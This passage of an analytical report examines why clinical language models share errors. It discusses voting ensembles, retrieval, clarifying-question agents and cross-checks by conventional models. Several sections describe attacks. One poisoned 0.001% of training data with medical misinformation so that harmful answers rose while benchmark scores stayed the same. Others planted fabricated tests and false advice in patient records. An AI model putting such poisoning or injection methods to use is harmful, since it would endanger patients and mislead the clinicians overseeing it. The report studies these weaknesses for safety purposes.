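Voting never changed accuracy or the high-risk rate by more than one point. Without added material, the vote was only 0.2 points more accurate than the average single run, because the runs rarely disagreed. The prompt may partly explain this, since it told the models to give only a letter. Models that don't reason by default therefore had no varied lines of reasoning for a vote to combine.

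The study measured confidence by agreement between runs, on an entropy scale where 100% means every run gave the same answer. Across all 34 models, closed-book confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. In 7.5% of all closed-book cases, every run made the same high-risk error. These cases made up more than half of the high-risk errors, and a hospital that reviewed only answers on which runs disagreed would have missed them.

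### Three models with the same wrong answer

The study also combined models in four fixed groups of three, each deciding by majority vote. These are the closed-book results:

| Group | Accuracy: best member | Accuracy: vote | High-risk errors: safest member | High-risk errors: vote | All three chose the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized models from three developers | 86.9% | 86.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
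| Large models from three developers | 88.4% | 85.5% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Three sizes of Qwen | 79.9% | 80.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Mixed sizes and developers | 82.9% | 80.0% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

Averaged over the four groups and three conditions, the vote was 0.9 points less accurate than the best member, and its rate of high-risk errors was 0.8 points higher. Its rate of "dangerously overconfident" errors, which are high-risk or unsafe wrong answers with a confidence of at least 80%, was 1.7 points higher. The study's summary describes the groups' change in high-risk errors, relative to the best member, as "negative", which means more errors because the sign is reversed for safety measures.

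This comparison is somewhat unfair to voting. The study picked the best member separately for each measure, using the same questions as the comparison, so the "best member" is sometimes two different models. The overconfidence result is weaker still, because the study calculated confidence differently for groups than for single models. If a model gives one option in 17 of 20 runs and another in three, its confidence is 85% by the group method but only about 74% by the single-model method. Closed-book voting did beat the average of a group's members by about 2.6 points of accuracy.

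The last column shows what the study calls synchronized failure, which averaged 5.9% closed-book and 6.5% with standard retrieval. If the three large models' errors were independent, they would all be wrong on at most 0.4% of questions, but they chose the same wrong option on 7.0%. Unanimous errors made up about 35% of the groups' wrong votes closed-book and 45% with retrieval, where every model read the same text.

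Many of the dangerous errors came from a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the 34 models chose a high-risk option. On one diagnosis in children's neuroradiology, all 34 were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. Some of these questions may be faulty. On three of them, over 60% of the models still chose a high-risk option after reading the radiologist's explanation of the correct answer.

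### Where shared errors come from

Models can share an error that they learned from their training data. For example, any model trained on old text could repeat the outdated Australian rules that *AusClinBench* found. Even a little false text may be enough to cause harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. A hospital that chose its models by such scores could therefore select several with the same fault. Checking the responses against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, though about one alarm in five was false.

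A false detail in the patient's record can mislead models whatever their training, because they all read the same record. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis* with 300 invented cases, checked by physicians. Each contained one fabricated laboratory test, sign or disease, such as "serum neurostatin", a blood test that does not exist (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the answers elaborated on the fabricated detail. A warning that some of the information might be wrong reduced the average from 66% to 44% (EMARKETER, *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*). These rates count all answers that accepted the detail, whether or not the final advice was harmful.

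In a later study, researchers inserted false advice into real hospital discharge notes. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) reports that they sent more than a million prompts to nine models, which often repeated the advice. One altered note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Eyal Klang, a senior author on the study, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that the wording of a claim affects these models more than whether it is correct. If so, having a second model read the same professional-sounding note would be a poor safeguard.

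*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured how often a false detail changes the diagnosis, which neither study above shows. In its simulated consultations, Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient in 85 cases, and five newer models took turns as the doctor. In some consultations, the patient invented symptoms that pointed to another disease. For example, a patient whose dizziness had a harmless inner-ear cause might also report slurred speech and blurred vision, which suggest a brief loss of blood supply to the brain. In others, the patient withheld facts, such as how short the dizzy spells were.

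| Model acting as doctor | Correct: cooperative patient | Correct: patient withholds facts | Correct: patient invents symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% |

Accuracy fell by 19 to 31 points when the patient invented symptoms and by 6 to 14 when the patient withheld facts. Invented symptoms also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 21 points to 14, so choosing a better model helped less.

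Asking more questions did not protect the models from invented symptoms. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 used 17 to 18 rounds of questions with a cooperative patient, compared with 9 to 11 for Claude and Gemini. In the hardest test of withholding, where the patient also dominated the conversation, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek lost less information. But when the patient invented symptoms, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 20 points, the same drop as Qwen, which asked fewer questions. This test was severe, because the scripts pointed the models towards a particular wrong diagnosis and the models could not do a physical examination, which might have exposed some of the inventions.

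Social bias can also affect every answer, for instance if models learned from records of unequal care. There is little evidence on how combining answers affects this bias. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* reports that Brown and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than conventional prediction models on measures of both accuracy and fairness. Both GPT models are old, and the comparison doesn't address voting.

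Arithmetic suggests that voting could make a social bias larger or smaller. Suppose a model refers men with a certain pain to a specialist in 55% of runs and otherwise identical women in 45%. A majority vote over 15 runs changes these rates to about 65% and 35%, so the gap grows from 10 points to about 31. If the rates start at 90% and 80%, nearly everyone gets a referral after voting and the gap almost disappears. A hospital that uses voting should therefore check the voted answers for bias, because single answers may show a very different gap.

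### Adding evidence to the prompt

If the models lack knowledge, the obvious remedy is to supply it. These are the averages for all 34 models under the six RadSaFE-200 conditions:

| Material in the prompt | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
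| Standard retrieval: passages from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval: a report compiled from several searches | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Radiologist's explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The radiologist's explanation improved accuracy by almost 21 points, but the radiologist wrote it knowing the answer. For one question about stents in leg arteries, the correct option is that patients should take two clot-preventing drugs afterwards. The explanation states that two such drugs reduce clotting after a stent and that guidelines recommend them, so a model only has to match the option to the explanation. The 94.1% therefore measures how well models use a correct and relevant passage, which a hospital's search software will not always find.

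The same problem affects tests of software that detects fabricated medical statements. *MedFabric* (2026) argues that such tests overstate performance because they supply the passage that settles the question. In real use, the software must find its own evidence, and that evidence is often wrong.

Retrieval from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, improved accuracy by only 2.5 points in the standard version and 4.6 in the agentic one. The agentic version did not reduce dangerously overconfident errors compared with closed-book prompting. Filling the prompt with as much text as possible added half a point of accuracy and made the models 50% slower.

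Retrieval can also create shared errors. The agentic system wrote one report per question, and all 34 models read it. On one chest question, 82% of the models chose a high-risk option without retrieval, 18% with standard retrieval, and 100% after reading the agentic report. On a neuroradiology question, the report reduced the share choosing a high-risk option from 62% to zero. When one report can change nearly every model's answer, the models' agreement mostly reflects the quality of that report. Running a separate search for each model might preserve more independence, though the study did not test this.

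The RadSaFE-200 study concludes that the evidence a model receives matters more for safety than the choice of model. The evidence condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family for 8%. But much of the variation between conditions comes from the two that used the radiologist's explanations, which no hospital could have for a new question. Average accuracy under the other four conditions ranged only from 73.5% to 78.1%, while the model families differed by about 18 points when answering closed-book. Among the options a hospital has, the choice of model may well matter more than the method of retrieval.

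### Asking for the missing fact

No reference work contains an allergy that the patient hasn't mentioned. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, built a program that questions the patient before a language model answers. It looks up diagnoses that fit the stated symptoms in a medical database and treats them as equally likely. It then asks the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most. If $H$ is the current entropy and $H_a$ the entropy after answer $a$, which has the probability $P(a)$, the expected gain is

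$$G = H - \sum_a P(a)H_a$$

Four equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 2 bits. A question that divides them two and two leaves 1 bit either way, a gain of 1 bit. A question that separates one diagnosis from the other three leaves 0 bits a quarter of the time and 1.58 bits otherwise, an average gain of only 0.81 bits. The program would start with the first question, but a doctor might start with the second if the diagnosis it singles out is meningitis. The formula doesn't account for how dangerous or common each disease is.

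Abbasian and colleagues tested the program on 1,034 synthetic patients, hiding about half of each patient's symptoms. The table averages the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, and three closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

| First diagnosis correct at the level of | Direct answer | Model first rephrased the question | Program first asked the patient |
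|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 79.1% | 79.7% | 89.5% |
| Group of related diagnoses | 35.4% | 34.3% | 79.5% |
| Exact diagnosis | 3.5% | 4.9% | 66.0% |

Rephrasing made little difference because it added no facts. The gain in exact diagnoses is probably inflated. Answering "viral sinusitis" for every patient would have been right 29% of the time, far more often than the models' direct answers, so the models may often have given a reasonable diagnosis but named it differently from the records. The program also passed its remaining candidate diagnoses to the model, which would help the model pick the expected name. A fairer test would also give a model the full list of symptoms without those candidates.

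In a separate test, each model answered two of the diagnosis questions 500 times. One patient had acute viral pharyngitis, a viral sore throat. Without the hidden symptoms, several combinations of model and prompt answered "acute tonsillitis" all 500 times, so more runs would not have exposed the error. After the program asked its questions, each model's most common answer was correct for both patients. But the test covered only two cases. Abbasian and colleagues also ran the questioning only once per case and reused the result, so the test can't show whether the program would ask the same questions again.

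The benefit was less consistent for questions about whether a food was safe for someone with an unstated health condition. Of 186 unsafe foods, Claude Opus 4.8 approved 42 when it answered directly and 6 after the program asked its questions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number rose from 5 to 26. Gemini had been more cautious when it answered directly, and had also rejected more safe foods.

In both tests, software answered the program's questions accurately from the hidden information. Real patients may misunderstand a question or not know the answer, and the simulated consultations by Luo and colleagues show how much a false answer can worsen the results.

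### A check by a separately trained model

A model trained on hospital outcomes learns from different data than a language model does, so it might make different mistakes. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* allows a test of this. Its researchers trained XGBoost, the decision-tree method, on 8,000 hospital admissions to predict acute kidney injury. They then compared it on 300 other patients with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model that saw four worked examples:

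| | Qwen right | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost right | 65.3% | 17.0% |
| XGBoost wrong | 3.0% | 14.7% |

If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 5.6% of the patients. Both were wrong on 14.7%, a phi coefficient of 0.51. That is slightly above the average of 0.46 for the six models that interpreted chest radiographs, so using a very different kind of model did not guarantee different errors. Some of the overlap probably comes from patients whose outcome was hard to predict from the record by any method.

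XGBoost was still a useful check on Qwen. Reviewing the 60 patients on whom the two disagreed would have caught 51 of Qwen's 95 errors, compared with about 19 in a random sample of 60. Qwen's stated confidence could not have identified these errors, because it was nearly the same for every patient.

Agreement between the two was less informative. When they agreed, they were right 82% of the time, about the same as XGBoost's accuracy over all patients, so agreement from Qwen was no reason to trust an XGBoost prediction more. A hospital that already has the better predictor should use it for the prediction itself. Comparing the two makes more sense when the hospital uses the language model for something else, such as explaining a patient's risk in words, and wants to know when the explanation conflicts with the data.

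The researchers also gave Qwen the five factors that had most influenced XGBoost's prediction for each patient, which raised Qwen's accuracy from 68.3% to 75.3%. But the two models then ranked the same factor as most important for 82% of patients, up from 1%, largely because Qwen had XGBoost's list in its input. A hospital that shares information between the models like this may get better predictions, but it can no longer treat their agreement as independent confirmation.
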